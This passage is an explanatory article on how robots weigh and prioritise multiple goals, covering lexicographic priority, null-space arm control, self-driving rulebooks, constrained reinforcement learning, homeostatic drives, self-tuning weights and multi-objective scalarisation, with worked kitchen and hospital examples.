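A robot's computer stores each measurement with a limited number of digits, so the higher goal has finitely many levels and a utility function can represent its strict priority. Zheng shows in *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences* that when goals have infinitely many levels, such a function exists exactly when the levels of every goal except the lowest-priority one can be put in a list.

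### When a large weight is enough

Suppose safety comes in steps of 0.1 and the mission's utility runs from 0 to 1. With a weight of w on safety, one step is worth 0.1w, while the whole mission is worth at most 1. Any weight above 10 therefore gives the same ranking as strict priority. In general, the weight must exceed

(range of the lower goals' weighted total) / (smallest step of the higher goal)

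In the kitchen, the apples, battery and drawer together can add at most 6 points. Strict priority requires a weight above 600 on the child's safety if the robot measures its distance from her to the nearest centimetre, and above 6,000 if it measures to the nearest millimetre. As the measurement steps shrink towards zero, the required weight grows without limit, so no finite weight can guarantee strict priority for a continuous goal.

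A weighted sum also needs very large weights to keep many goals in strict order. With ten goals, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a weight of 1 on the lowest, the top goal needs a weight of more than 2 billion. A robot learning from that sum would have trouble noticing the lowest goal. It is easier to compare outcomes one goal at a time, in order of priority.

A designer can also compress the lower goal instead of enlarging the higher one. If the higher goal x comes in whole steps and the lower goal y has no upper limit, Zheng uses

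U(x, y) = x + arctan(y) / π

The second term always stays between −½ and ½, so it can never make up for a whole step of x.

If safety can be any fraction between 0 and 1, there is no smallest step, so no weight on safety is large enough to give it strict priority over the mission, but a utility function still exists. One can be built by listing the fractions and giving the first a jump of ½, the second a jump of ¼, and so on. The utility of an outcome is the sum of the jumps of all fractions smaller than its safety level, plus up to half of that level's own jump, depending on how well the mission goes. (Zheng's printed formula instead adds the jumps of the fractions earlier in the list, which would rank safety levels by their place in the list.) Such a function would be useless for reading or correcting a robot's trade-offs.

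A large weight has the same effect as strict priority only when the robot knows what its actions will do. Suppose harming someone has a utility of −1,000 and completing the mission has a utility of 1. The robot will never choose certain harm, but if it maximises expected utility, it will accept any risk of harm below one in a thousand to complete the mission.

### A robot that never moves

Refusing all such risks can also keep the robot from doing useful work. Suppose carrying apples across the kitchen has a two-in-a-billion chance of hurting someone, and standing still with the arm folded has a one-in-a-billion chance. If safety has strict priority, the robot always stands still. The apples affect its choice only when two options carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens when risk is continuous. The robot's risk estimates are also unlikely to be accurate to one part in a billion,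 so errors in the estimates may determine what it does.

In a simulation by Skalse and colleagues, an agent had to cross a grid quickly without entering unsafe squares, and at each step it had a 10 per cent chance of moving in a random direction. The safest algorithm they tested gave safety strict priority and earned no reward. Two other strict-priority algorithms earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the competing methods, so the outcome also depends on how the agent learns.

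A defender of strict priority could reply that a robot that never moves isn't safe either if its job is to bring someone's medicine. The designer could count a missed dose as harm under the safety goal, but would then still have to set an exchange rate between missed doses and collisions.

A better reply is to make safety count only up to a threshold. If T is the level of safety that is good enough, the robot first minimises the shortfall

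max(0, T − s)

and every option with s at or above T ties at zero. The next goal then decides. Suppose the robot can pass the child at 3 metres in ten minutes, at 90 centimetres in one minute, or at 40 centimetres in half a minute. With strict priority and no threshold, it takes ten minutes. With a threshold of 50 centimetres it takes one, and it rejects the shortest route however urgent the apples are. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, takes up this variant for robots and other agents that learn.

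The threshold also makes the robot pass at 50 centimetres rather than 2 metres to save a single second, because extra distance beyond the threshold has no value. The designer can fix this by also including distance as an ordinary weighted goal at a lower priority. Below the threshold, distance still has strict priority. If no route through a narrow hallway gives 50 centimetres, the robot will make a ten-minute detour to improve its clearance from 44 centimetres to 45. A pass-or-fail rule would prevent that detour, but it would also treat 44 centimetres and 2 centimetres as equally bad.

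### Robot arms: using the freedom that is left

Robot arms can often perform their most important task exactly and still have some freedom of movement. Placing the hand at a point fixes only three coordinates, so an arm with seven joints can reach that point in many different postures. *Null-space control* uses this freedom for lower-priority tasks.

Consider a simpler robot, a cart on a counter with a telescopic arm. The hand's speed is the cart's speed plus the speed at which the arm extends. The first task is to follow an apple moving at 10 centimetres per second, and the second is to keep the cart still to save energy. The controller works as follows:

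1. It finds the smallest motion that achieves the first task, which is 5 for the cart and 5 for the arm.
2. It finds all the motions that don't move the hand. Here, these are the ones in which the cart and the arm move by equal and opposite amounts. They form the *null space* of the first task.
3. From the null space, it picks the motion that helps the second task most, which is −5 for the cart and 5 for the arm.
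4. It adds the two motions. The cart stays still, the arm extends at 10, and the hand keeps up with the apple.

In general, a matrix J₁, called the Jacobian, converts the speeds of the joints into the speed of the first task. Its pseudo-inverse J₁⁺ converts a desired task speed v₁ back into the smallest joint speeds that produce it. The robot's joint speeds are then

q̇ = J₁⁺v₁ + (I − J₁⁺J₁)z

where I is the identity matrix and z is any motion that would help the second task. The bracket removes the part of z that would disturb the first task. For the cart, it turns a command of (−10, 0) into (−5, 5).

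The bracket can also remove part of the intended effect. A command of −5 for the cart alone becomes (−2.5, 2.5), so the cart moves at half the commanded speed. *Improving Redundancy Availability* (2020) gives a formula for z that accounts for this loss and brings the second task as close to its target as the first permits.

Bruno Siciliano and Jean-Jacques Slotine extended the method to any number of tasks in 1991. In the version De Luca teaches in *Robots with kinematic redundancy*, the controller takes the tasks in order of priority. For each task, it picks the best motion from those the higher tasks leave open, and the set of open motions shrinks each time. Patil, Funada and colleagues (2025) explain in *Task Hierarchical Control via Null-Space Projection and Path Integral Approach* that if the tasks don't conflict, each uses up as many degrees of freedom as it has dimensions. A seven-joint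 arm has four degrees of freedom left after placing its hand at a point, but only one if the hand must also have a particular orientation. Once none are left, further tasks have no effect.

To avoid an obstacle, a robot has to stay outside a region rather than hit a target. De Luca's lecture shows how controllers can express such limits with inequalities and, when these conflict, violate the lower-priority ones as little as possible. The humanoid robot HRP2 used a similar scheme to avoid an obstacle, look at an object and reach for it, in any order of priority, while keeping its balance. A controller can also handle the joints' physical limits separately from the list of tasks. If a hand movement would require a joint to turn too fast, the controller first shifts motion to other joints, and if that isn't enough, it slows the hand without changing its direction.

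This method is still in use. A robot arm controller in *ToMPC* (2026) uses the null space to keep lower-priority tasks from interfering with higher-priority ones. The method's main weakness is that it doesn't plan ahead. *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition* (2022) describes a robot that drives straight towards its goal until it reaches an obstacle, then stops to avoid a collision instead of driving around it. As a partial remedy, Patil and colleagues propose choosing one task's commands by simulating many possible futures and leaving the other tasks to simpler controllers.

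### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

A planner can avoid getting stuck in this way if it ranks whole trajectories. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy did this for its self-driving cars. Each rule scores a trajectory by how badly the trajectory breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might measure how long the car exceeds 45 kilometres per hour, and a rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The planner never rejects a situation as impossible, so if every option breaks a rule, it uses these scores to look for the least bad one.

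A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with priorities between some of them. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better. This ordering is lexicographic when the rules form a single ranked list; otherwise, some trajectories may not be comparable.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle in the car's lane. The car can drive into the blockage, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary and keep a greater distance. Getting past the blockage has the highest priority, and path length has the lowest. The other two rules, staying in lane and keeping clear of the obstacle, are not ranked against each other at first. This ordering rules out the blocked path but doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past or cross the boundary. A developer can rank the two rules later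 without reversing any existing preference. In a test with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle, the car stayed in its lane when lane keeping ranked above clearance and crossed the boundary when clearance ranked higher.

The clearance rule in this test was max(0, C₀ − l), where l is the distance to the parked vehicle and C₀ is a threshold. Without the threshold, a car that ranked clearance above path length would swing out as far as it could, however long the detour. Developers can also use weights within a rank while keeping strict priority between ranks. Censi and colleagues, for example, used a weighted sum of two rules of equal rank, one about changing lanes near an intersection and one about turning.

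In a more troubling test, the researchers fed the planner false data showing two oncoming vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and needed about 13 metres to stop at the braking limit they had set. With one rule for all collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more time to slow down. With a higher-ranked rule against collisions for which the car would be at fault, it stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed into the vehicle driving on the wrong side. Under that ranking, the planner would stay in its lane however fast the blameless crash was. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation, rather than engineers, should set priorities involving safety and liability.

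nuTonomy's cars had about 15 rules at the time. The researchers estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

### A weight that adjusts itself

Robots that learn by trial and error can treat a threshold as a limit on their behaviour. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the robot receives a cost as well as a reward at each step, and looks for a policy that solves

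maximise J(R) subject to J(C) ≤ b

where J(R) is the expected return, J(C) is the expected total or average cost, and b is the limit. A robot might collect as many apples as it can, for example, while averaging at most one close call every four days.

A common way to solve this problem is to turn the limit into a penalty with a changing weight. The weight λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the robot maximises

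L = J(R) − λ(J(C) − b)

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ. It raises λ if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below, but never to less than zero. In *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), where a six-legged robot learns to stand up, every multiplier starts at zero and changes at regular intervals during training.

Suppose the kitchen robot's return equals its speed v, which is at most 1 metre per second. It has v² close calls per day, and the limit is 0.25. In each round, the robot finds the best speed for the current multiplier, and the algorithm then adds the excess in close calls, v² − 0.25, to the multiplier.

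| Round | Multiplier | Best speed (m/s) | Close calls per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Eventually | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The final multiplier is the rate at which the robot's speed could increase as the limit on close calls is raised slightly. If the owner allowed 0.01 more close calls per day, the robot could go about 0.01 metres per second faster. If the robot could meet the limit at top speed, the multiplier would stay at zero.

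A designer who had guessed a fixed weight of 1 would have got the same robot, but with the multiplier nobody has to guess. Suppose the kitchen gets busier and close calls double at every speed. A robot retrained with the old weight of 1 would slow to 0.25 metres per second and have only half the close calls its owner allows. With an adjusting multiplier, it would settle at about 0.35 metres per second and have as many close calls as the owner allows.

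The form of a limit determines what it protects against. A limit of 0.25 close calls per day on average permits four in one day if the next 15 days have none. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) instead limits the probability of a violation for Bolt, a two-legged robot. The strictest form requires the robot to respect the limit at every time step. If no policy can meet a limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the task counts for almost nothing, and the robot again learns never to move. The robot can also break its limits during training, which is a good reason to train it in simulation.

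### Learning goals in order

A designer may want a robot to be as safe as possible without knowing how safe it can be. Skalse and colleagues developed a form of lexicographic reinforcement learning that compares each option with the best available one instead of a fixed limit.

In one version, the robot learns a score for each action on each goal, estimating the return it can expect. It keeps only the actions whose safety score is within a small tolerance of the best, then compares those on the second goal, and so on down the list. Suppose the safety scores are 0.98 for waiting, 0.97 for going round the table and 0.60 for reaching past the child. With a tolerance of 0.02, waiting and going round both remain, and the robot chooses between them by their scores on the apple goal. With a tolerance of 0.005, only waiting remains, so the robot waits.

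The tolerance applies at every step, so small sacrifices can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that the long-run loss on the first goal is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a γ of 0.99, the loss could be as large as 1. They guarantee exact strict priority only when the tolerance is smaller than any difference between two actions' scores, and a designer usually can't know those differences in advance.

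The other version adjusts a single policy directly. It improves the policy on the first goal, then on the second, using Lagrange multipliers to keep performance on the first within a tolerance of the level already reached. To save time, the algorithm works on all the goals at once but adjusts more slowly for the lower-priority ones. Each update is then a weighted sum of improvements on the separate goals, so a robot can learn strict priority through changing weights.

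Skalse and colleagues compared their methods with three constrained learning algorithms, running each ten times per environment. In a task where a cart had to balance a pole without leaving a safe area, the version with separate scores earned the most reward of the safer algorithms. At a simulated road intersection with dense traffic, every algorithm had about as many collisions as a driver that acted at random, but still learned to earn more reward. They describe this as failing gracefully, because the lower goal still improves when the higher one is too hard. It would be better for a real car to refuse to drive in that situation, but strict priority only ranks the available policies and doesn't guarantee that any of them is safe enough.

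### Limits and penalties on walking robots

Two experiments from 2026 compared limits with penalty weights on real humanoid robots. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a child-sized robot, to walk efficiently. The usual approach subtracts a weighted energy penalty from the reward, and testing a single weight can take hours or days of training. Huang and colleagues instead set limits on energy use and on departures from a symmetrical gait, and enforced them with Lagrange multipliers. The robot used about 2.3 times less energy than one trained with weighted rewards, and about 6 times less than one that used model predictive control, which plans movements with a mathematical model. It also walked with lighter steps and less shaking.

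Since a well-chosen fixed weight can often produce the same behaviour as a limit, the factor of 2.3 partly reflects how hard it is to find good weights. The limits needed tuning too. The researchers adjusted the energy limit in small steps, though this was at least a physical quantity they could measure. They also warn that adding more limits, such as one on collisions between the robot's own limbs, can leave a humanoid too few ways to walk.

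Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid to keep its arms steady while its legs reacted to uneven ground. They set separate limits, for example a maximum joint acceleration of 20 radians per second squared for the arms and 600 for the legs and waist. They chose the limits after measuring how an ordinary walking policy moved.

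The DeCap method works without multipliers. During training, a movement that comes close to a limit may end the episode, so the robot loses all its later rewards. The chance of this begins at 70 per cent of the limit. At 85 per cent of the limit, the chance per step is 37.5 per cent for the arms and about 19 per cent for the legs. It keeps rising beyond the limit, so DeCap penalises violations severely but doesn't rule them out.

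In simulation, the researchers trained each method three times and measured how abruptly the robot's commands and joints changed. Lower numbers mean smoother arms:

| Method | Change in arm commands | Arm acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty on changing commands | 4.57 | 19.36 |
| Weighted smoothness rewards | 1.72 | 7.32 |
| Three other constraint methods | 1.57 to 1.76 | 7.19 to 8.42 |
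| DeCap without the early warning | 0.83 | 4.00 |
| DeCap | 0.65 | 3.80 |

Compared with smoothness rewards, DeCap reduced changes in the real robot's upper-body commands by a factor of 2.50 and upper-body acceleration by a factor of 2.18. The same limits worked on terrain including grass, gravel and slopes.

However, the three other constraint methods did no better overall than weighted rewards on the arms, and two of them did worse on the legs. DeCap kept most of its improvement without the early warning, so the improvement probably comes from the tight, separate limits on the arms. Separate penalty weights for the arms and legs might achieve some of the same effect. DeCap still uses a weighted sum for the rest of its task, including walking speed and body height.

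Weighted penalties can also work well when there are few of them. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) replaced the usual 20 or more reward terms with a short list that included a penalty on abrupt changes in commands. That was enough for two kinds of humanoid, including the G1, to learn to walk robustly over rough ground. A limit is most useful when the designer knows an acceptable physical value but not how heavily to penalize exceeding it.

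## Priorities that change with need and circumstance

A robot has more reason to recharge at 10 per cent charge than at 90. Designers often express the urgency of an unmet need or mission as a *drive*, a number that falls to zero once the robot meets the need or completes the mission. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) traces the concept to the psychologist Clark Hull, who made drives the basis of a theory of animal motivation in 1943.

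### Reward as a reduction in drive

Animals keep their temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow bounds. Biologists call this *homeostasis*. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, used it to define a reward for reinforcement learning. Each internal variable has a set-point, meaning its ideal value. The drive is the distance between the animal's current state and its set-points:

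D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current value of the first variable and h₁* is its set-point. The numbers n and m determine how the shortfalls combine, and if both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

An action has a negative reward if it moves the state away from the set-points, so eating is rewarding for a hungry animal but punishing for an overfed one.

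Suppose a mopping robot regulates its battery charge and the water in its tank, which both have a set-point of 1, and suppose n = 4 and m = 2. If the tank is full, the drive is the square of the battery's shortfall. Charging from 10 to 30 per cent reduces the drive from 0.81 to 0.49, for a reward of 0.32. Charging from 70 to 90 per cent reduces it from 0.09 to 0.01, for a reward of only 0.08. The table gives the reward for the same 20 points of charge at other water levels:

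| Water in the tank | Charging from 10 to 30% | Charging from 70 to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.005 |

In every row, the same charge is worth more when the battery is nearly empty. It is also worth less when the tank is low. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this second effect because a strong need often suppresses others in animals, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

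In a robot, the second effect can cause trouble. Suppose the robot also has a mission worth 0.25 that isn't part of the drive formula. At 10 per cent charge with a full tank, it recharges, because 0.32 is more than 0.25. If the tank is at 10 per cent too, charging and adding 20 points of water are each worth only 0.20, so the robot carries on with its mission even though it has two urgent needs instead of one. A designer can avoid this by adding up the squared shortfalls without taking a root. Charging is then worth 0.32 or 0.08 however much water is in the tank.

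Both formulas also make the robot cautious. With a full tank, a battery certain to be at 50 per cent gives a drive of 0.25. An even chance of 10 or 90 per cent gives an average drive of 0.41, so the robot prefers the certain 50 per cent.

### Why future rewards need a discount

If the robot receives a reward for each reduction in drive, it might seem to have a reason to run its battery down and enjoy recharging it. Keramati and Gutkin proved that this doesn't pay if later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ below 1, the return over a long run is

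G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The robot can't change D₀, so it gets the highest return by keeping the discounted total of its later drives as low as possible.

Without discounting, the rewards over a day add up to the drive in the morning minus the drive at night, because the intermediate drives cancel out. A robot that lets its battery fall to 2 per cent and recharges just before midnight therefore gets the same total as one that stays nearly full all day. A designer could fix this by discounting future rewards or by penalising the drive itself at every step. But when Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) tested rewards of this general kind in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, those based on the change in drive performed best.

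A robot that learns from these rewards can also act before a need arises. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an animal received a cue before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and learned to start warming itself at the cue. Similarly, a robot might learn to recharge at 80 per cent before a long trip. It can also learn to accept a small loss before a gain, such as the charge it uses driving to the charger.

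Keramati and Gutkin also address how an agent can learn that extreme states are bad without entering them. Their simulated agent moved its internal state up or down one unit at a time. It started 30 units from the set-point and, in a million steps, never got more than 40 units away, because moving outwards reduced its reward long before it reached an extreme. This result is less reassuring for a robot, whose battery drains whatever it does. A robot that wanders at random while learning will end up with a flat battery unless it finds the charger in time.

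### State, utility or weight

A robot can stop cleaning and go to recharge, an apparent change in priorities, without any change in its utility function or weights. Suppose the mopping robot has a full tank and can either clean a room, which is worth 0.1, or spend the same time adding 20 points of charge. Charging is worth more than 0.1 only when the battery is below 65 per cent, so the robot cleans above that level and recharges below it.

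Three different things can alter its choice:

| What changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's state | The battery drains from 80 to 50 per cent | The robot stops cleaning and recharges |
| A priority weight | The owner doubles the weight on clean rooms | The robot cleans until the battery is at 40 per cent, not 65 |
| The shape of a utility | A new battery wears out quickly below 30 per cent, so the designer makes low charge cost more | Charging from 20 to 40 per cent gains value compared with charging from 60 to 80 |

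A robot may choose differently because its state, the weight it puts on charge, or the shape of its utility function for charge has changed. To find out which, an engineer can return the robot to an earlier state with the same options. If it makes the same choice as it did then, only its state had changed. If it doesn't, the engineer can test how it trades off different levels of charge against each other. Changing the weight on charge doesn't affect those trade-offs, but changing the shape of the utility function does.

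In the day-and-night scenario, the charger's utility also rises as the battery drains, although the function never changes. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) suggests that a robot could also adjust its priorities according to the current utility of each purpose and its chance of success. This risks counting utility twice. If the charger's utility is 1 minus the battery level, it is 0.7 at 30 per cent charge and 0.1 at 90 per cent, a ratio of 7 to 1. If the robot multiplies that utility by a priority weight proportional to it, the ratio becomes 49 to 1. The chance of success would also be counted twice if the robot maximises expected utility, which already includes it.

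Many changes in circumstances can also be treated as changes of state. In the kitchen example, the encoding for safety already includes the distance to the nearest person, so a child's arrival affects the robot's choices without a new weight. The Baxter robot that assembled parts handled visitors similarly. Romero and colleagues gave it a drive to satisfy people, but its control software switched off the goals linked to that drive when the cameras detected nobody. New weights are more useful when users change their minds or when the encodings leave out something that matters.

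A robot's priorities could also depend on the supply of chargers. *Adaptive motivation in a biomimetic action selection mechanism* describes a robot that adapts its motivation to how plentiful resources are. The paper reports that the robot could behave more economically when conditions allowed, without reducing its chances of survival. Its earlier adaptation also strongly affected how it chose between a scarce resource and a common one. Two such robots in the same state can therefore choose differently if their histories differ. That could be dangerous just after a move, for example if a robot that has adapted to a house with a charger in every room moves to a house with only one.

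### A robot that revises its own weights

If circumstances keep changing, the designer may want the robot to find suitable weights itself. *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* included a mechanism for this in 2006, and in 2021 Romero and colleagues tested their own simple evolutionary strategy on a Baxter robot. The robot's three drives were to put assembled parts in a storage area, get a supervisor's approval and keep enough light for its cameras.

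The weights started at 0.5. Halfway through the 20,000 time steps, the task expanded to include showing the parts to the supervisor. In each of the 40 trials of 500 steps, the robot either kept its current weights or tried new ones, and it adopted the new ones if they scored better.

The robot adapted to the new task, and Romero and colleagues concluded that only the order of the weights mattered. The robot's drives were either satisfied or not, which made the search easier. Three weights can have only six orders (ignoring ties), so 40 trials gave the robot a fair chance of finding a good one. If drives could be partly satisfied, many more combinations of weights could lead to different behaviour.

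The comparison with a robot whose weights stayed at 0.5 is also less informative than it looks, because if only the order of the weights matters, three equal weights provide no order. Comparing against a robot with a sensible fixed order, such as light first, then people, then assembly, would have been a harder test.

In the published description of the procedure, the robot tries to minimise a "global drive value", which should mean that lower scores are better. In the pseudocode, however, it adopts new weights when their score is higher. If the score is the total drive, the robot would keep whichever weights left its needs least satisfied. The step that produces the score is named "EvaluatePerformance", so the score is probably a measure of success and the mismatch a slip in notation.

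As printed, the procedure also measures each set of weights only once, when the robot first tries it, and keeps that score for comparison. This matters more after the task changes. Suppose the best weights produced ten parts per trial when the robot only had to assemble them. If the robot must now also show each part, the extra time might lower the best possible result to seven. No new weights could beat the old score of ten, so the robot would never change its weights. The real robot did adapt, so it may have measured its current weights again, as any robot in a changing environment should.

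### What should judge the weights

A robot that can alter its weights needs a way to tell whether an alteration is an improvement. If it uses the weighted total of its drives as the score, with lower totals being better, it can improve its score just by reducing the weight on an unmet drive.

Suppose a robot has a drive of 0.8 for approval and 0.4 for assembly, each with a weight of 0.5. It then cuts the weight on approval to 0.1 and starts to ignore people. It assembles slightly more, and its approval drive rises to the maximum:

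| Weights on approval and assembly | Approval drive | Assembly drive | Total with the robot's current weights | Total with fixed weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The robot's weighted total of unmet needs has more than halved under its current weights, but it would have risen slightly under fixed weights. If the robot set every weight to zero, its total would also be zero, and it would look perfectly satisfied whatever happened. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the robot can still move weight from unmet drives to satisfied ones. In this example, its total would still fall from 0.60 to about 0.42.

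The solution is to judge the weights by a criterion that doesn't contain them and that the robot can't change. In the table, this criterion is the total with fixed weights. Romero and colleagues plot the number of valid pieces for their 2021 experiment, which would also work. They don't explain in the text exactly how the robot calculated its global drive. The Lagrange multipliers in constrained learning also change during training, but a fixed limit on cost determines whether they rise or fall.

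With a fixed criterion, the adjustable weights are only a means of scoring well on it and no longer express what the user values. The robot can set them to whatever values score best. The designer still has to decide how much approval is worth compared with assembly, but does so when defining the criterion. If the criterion counts only finished pieces, the robot will satisfy people only as far as this helps it finish pieces.

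The measurements also have to be accurate. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like saccharin because its taste leads them to overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. A robot that rewards itself for touching a charger could make the same kind of mistake with a charger that has no power. Rewarding the measured rise in charge instead would avoid this mistake.

### Curiosity and missions

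Unlike some other drives, curiosity may never be satisfied. Romero and colleagues distinguish *homeostatic* drives, which can fall to zero, from *heterostatic* ones, which can't. In their 2020 experiment, the drive for novelty was heterostatic. A robot can always look for something new, so this drive stayed active even when the robot had finished its work and the room was bright.

The robot also had an "effectance" drive, which rose when something happened that it had failed to predict. While exploring, it accidentally pushed an orange block, then practised pushing it until it could predict the result and its interest faded. Later an object came between the pads of its gripper, which closed by reflex, so the robot practised grasping. Here too the state changes but the weights don't. The state is the robot's own knowledge, and an effect becomes less interesting as the robot learns to produce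 it.

Novelty had a weight of 0.6, lower than the weights on light, people and assembly. It guided the robot's behaviour only when the robot had no useful way to reduce its other drives. At one point the robot ran out of parts to assemble, and none of the goals it knew could reduce its high assembly drive. The novelty drive led it to try its skills at random, including asking a person for help. The person brought more parts, and the robot learned that having someone nearby was a step towards getting them. Curiosity helped the mission here because it had a low weight and the robot had no more useful goal to pursue.

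The effectance drive had a weight of 1.0, higher than assembly (0.85) and people (0.95). With this weight, the drive could outweigh the robot's work indefinitely if the robot came across something it could never learn to predict, such as a toy that moves at random, because its prediction error would stay high. Lowering the weight would help, as would basing the drive on how fast the error was falling instead of how large it was.

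*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes curiosity methods, which reward the robot for what is new in its surroundings, from rewards based on internal needs, which still guide the robot when nothing new is happening. Yoshida and colleagues regard the two as complementary, because a robot that has found water but no food has to keep using the water source while exploring for food.

Another approach is to direct curiosity towards the mission instead of making the two compete. In the 2025 experiment with coloured cubes, Cartoni and colleagues gave equal weight to curiosity, being near a relevant cube and lifting it. Curiosity could still lose influence during training, because its reward came from disagreement among the robot's predictive models, which tends to shrink as they learn. The other two rewards were always 0 or 1. If disagreement fell from 0.8 to 0.1, for example, curiosity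 would drop from 29 per cent of the total reward for holding up a cube to 5 per cent.

The robot's gains on the relevant cube included pushing it and placing it in a box, neither of which was directly rewarded, so its focus helped with more than the two behaviours the researchers had chosen to reward. The robot also did about as well as the unfocused robots at moving its arm into set postures. The experiment doesn't show that equal weights were the best choice, because the researchers didn't report trying others, or how much the rewards contributed, because starting the arm near a relevant cube may also have helped.

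### Urgency in a search for a beacon

A robot may also need to explore less as its battery runs down. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated this with four agents that searched a building for a radio beacon. The building was a 24-by-36-metre grid with walls and areas without GPS. A mission succeeded when the agents could locate the beacon to within about half a metre.

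Each agent had a "motivational signal":

M = 0.4(1 − b) + 0.4t

where b is the fraction of battery left and t is the fraction of the mission time used. The researchers picked the two weights by hand. The signal had two effects. At every step, the agent's reward fell by 0.6M, and its choices became less random, because the software divided the temperature of its softmax by 1 + M. (In this system, a higher temperature means more randomness, as usual.) With half the battery and half the time gone, M is 0.4. The reward then falls by 0.24 per step and the temperature by about 29 per cent.

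Shan and colleagues trained the agents for 1,200 missions and averaged the results over 40 simulations. Agents with the signal needed fewer steps to find the beacon under all four learning methods. The difference was largest for the two methods that didn't plan ahead. In one example, agents with the signal were heading for the beacon by the 100th mission, while those without it were still wandering. Both groups took direct routes by the 1,200th mission, so the signal mainly made learning faster in that example.

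The researchers compare the signal to hunger, which rises with need and falls after a meal. But the simulation has no charger, and elapsed time only increases, so the signal can never fall during a mission. It works more like a per-step penalty that keeps growing, which encourages short routes. The reduced randomness may help too, but the experiment can't separate these effects because the same signal produces both.

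The agents also can't learn different routes for different battery levels. They store the value of each action by position alone, so an agent in a given doorway uses the same values whether its battery is full or nearly empty. Battery level affects its immediate choice only by making that choice more or less random. Keramati and Gutkin's agents, by contrast, learn values for combinations of internal and external states. If a search robot's values depended on battery level as well as position, it could learn to take a long, safe route on a full battery and a shorter, riskier one when running low.

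## Combining goals under uncertainty and over time

The kitchen robot's utility function gives a number to one situation at a time, such as three apples in the basket and 15 per cent charge. A plan leads through many situations, and the robot usually can't be sure which ones. To compare plans, it has to combine its goals, add up results over time and average over the possible outcomes. The order of these steps doesn't matter if the utility is a weighted sum, but with other formulas it can change which plan comes out best.

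### Averaging first or last

Suppose a hospital robot delivers supplies to two wards on different floors, and the hospital's utility for a day is the number of deliveries to whichever ward gets fewer. The robot can take the first lift that arrives and stay all day on the floor it goes to, so the wards get either 10 and 0 deliveries or 0 and 10, depending on chance. Alternatively, it can go back and forth between the floors, but this takes time, so each ward gets only 4 deliveries.

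In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the robot receives a separate reward for each goal. Researchers in this field usually score a plan in one of two ways. Both *scalarise* the returns, which means turning a list of scores into a single number, but they do so at different points:

scalarised expected return = u(E[G])

expected scalarised return = E[u(G)]

Here G is the list of returns, one for each goal, u is the utility function, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The scalarised expected return averages the returns first and then applies u. The expected scalarised return applies u to the returns in each outcome and then averages the results.

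| Plan | Average deliveries | Scalarised expected return | Expected scalarised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the floor that chance picks | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Go back and forth | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example, in which one policy has the higher average return on both goals but a utility of zero on every run. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), the expected scalarised return is the right measure when the user's benefit comes from a single run. A hospital that borrows the robot for one day should therefore choose the second plan. The scalarised expected return suits a fleet, or a robot that does the same job for years, provided the wards care only about their long-run averages.

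Many real cases fall in between. Suppose the hospital judges each ward by its average over several days, and chance picks a new floor every morning. The expected utility of the first plan then depends on the number of days:

| Days in the average | 1 | 2 | 10 | 16 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of the first plan | 0 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.02 | Close to 5 |

The first plan overtakes the certain 4 at 16 days, so a hospital should choose it if its wards can wait a month for deliveries to even out, but not if they can wait only a week. A fleet of 16 robots gets the same benefit in a single day, but only if each robot's floor is random and independent of the others'. If a broken lift sends them all to the same floor, one ward still gets no deliveries.

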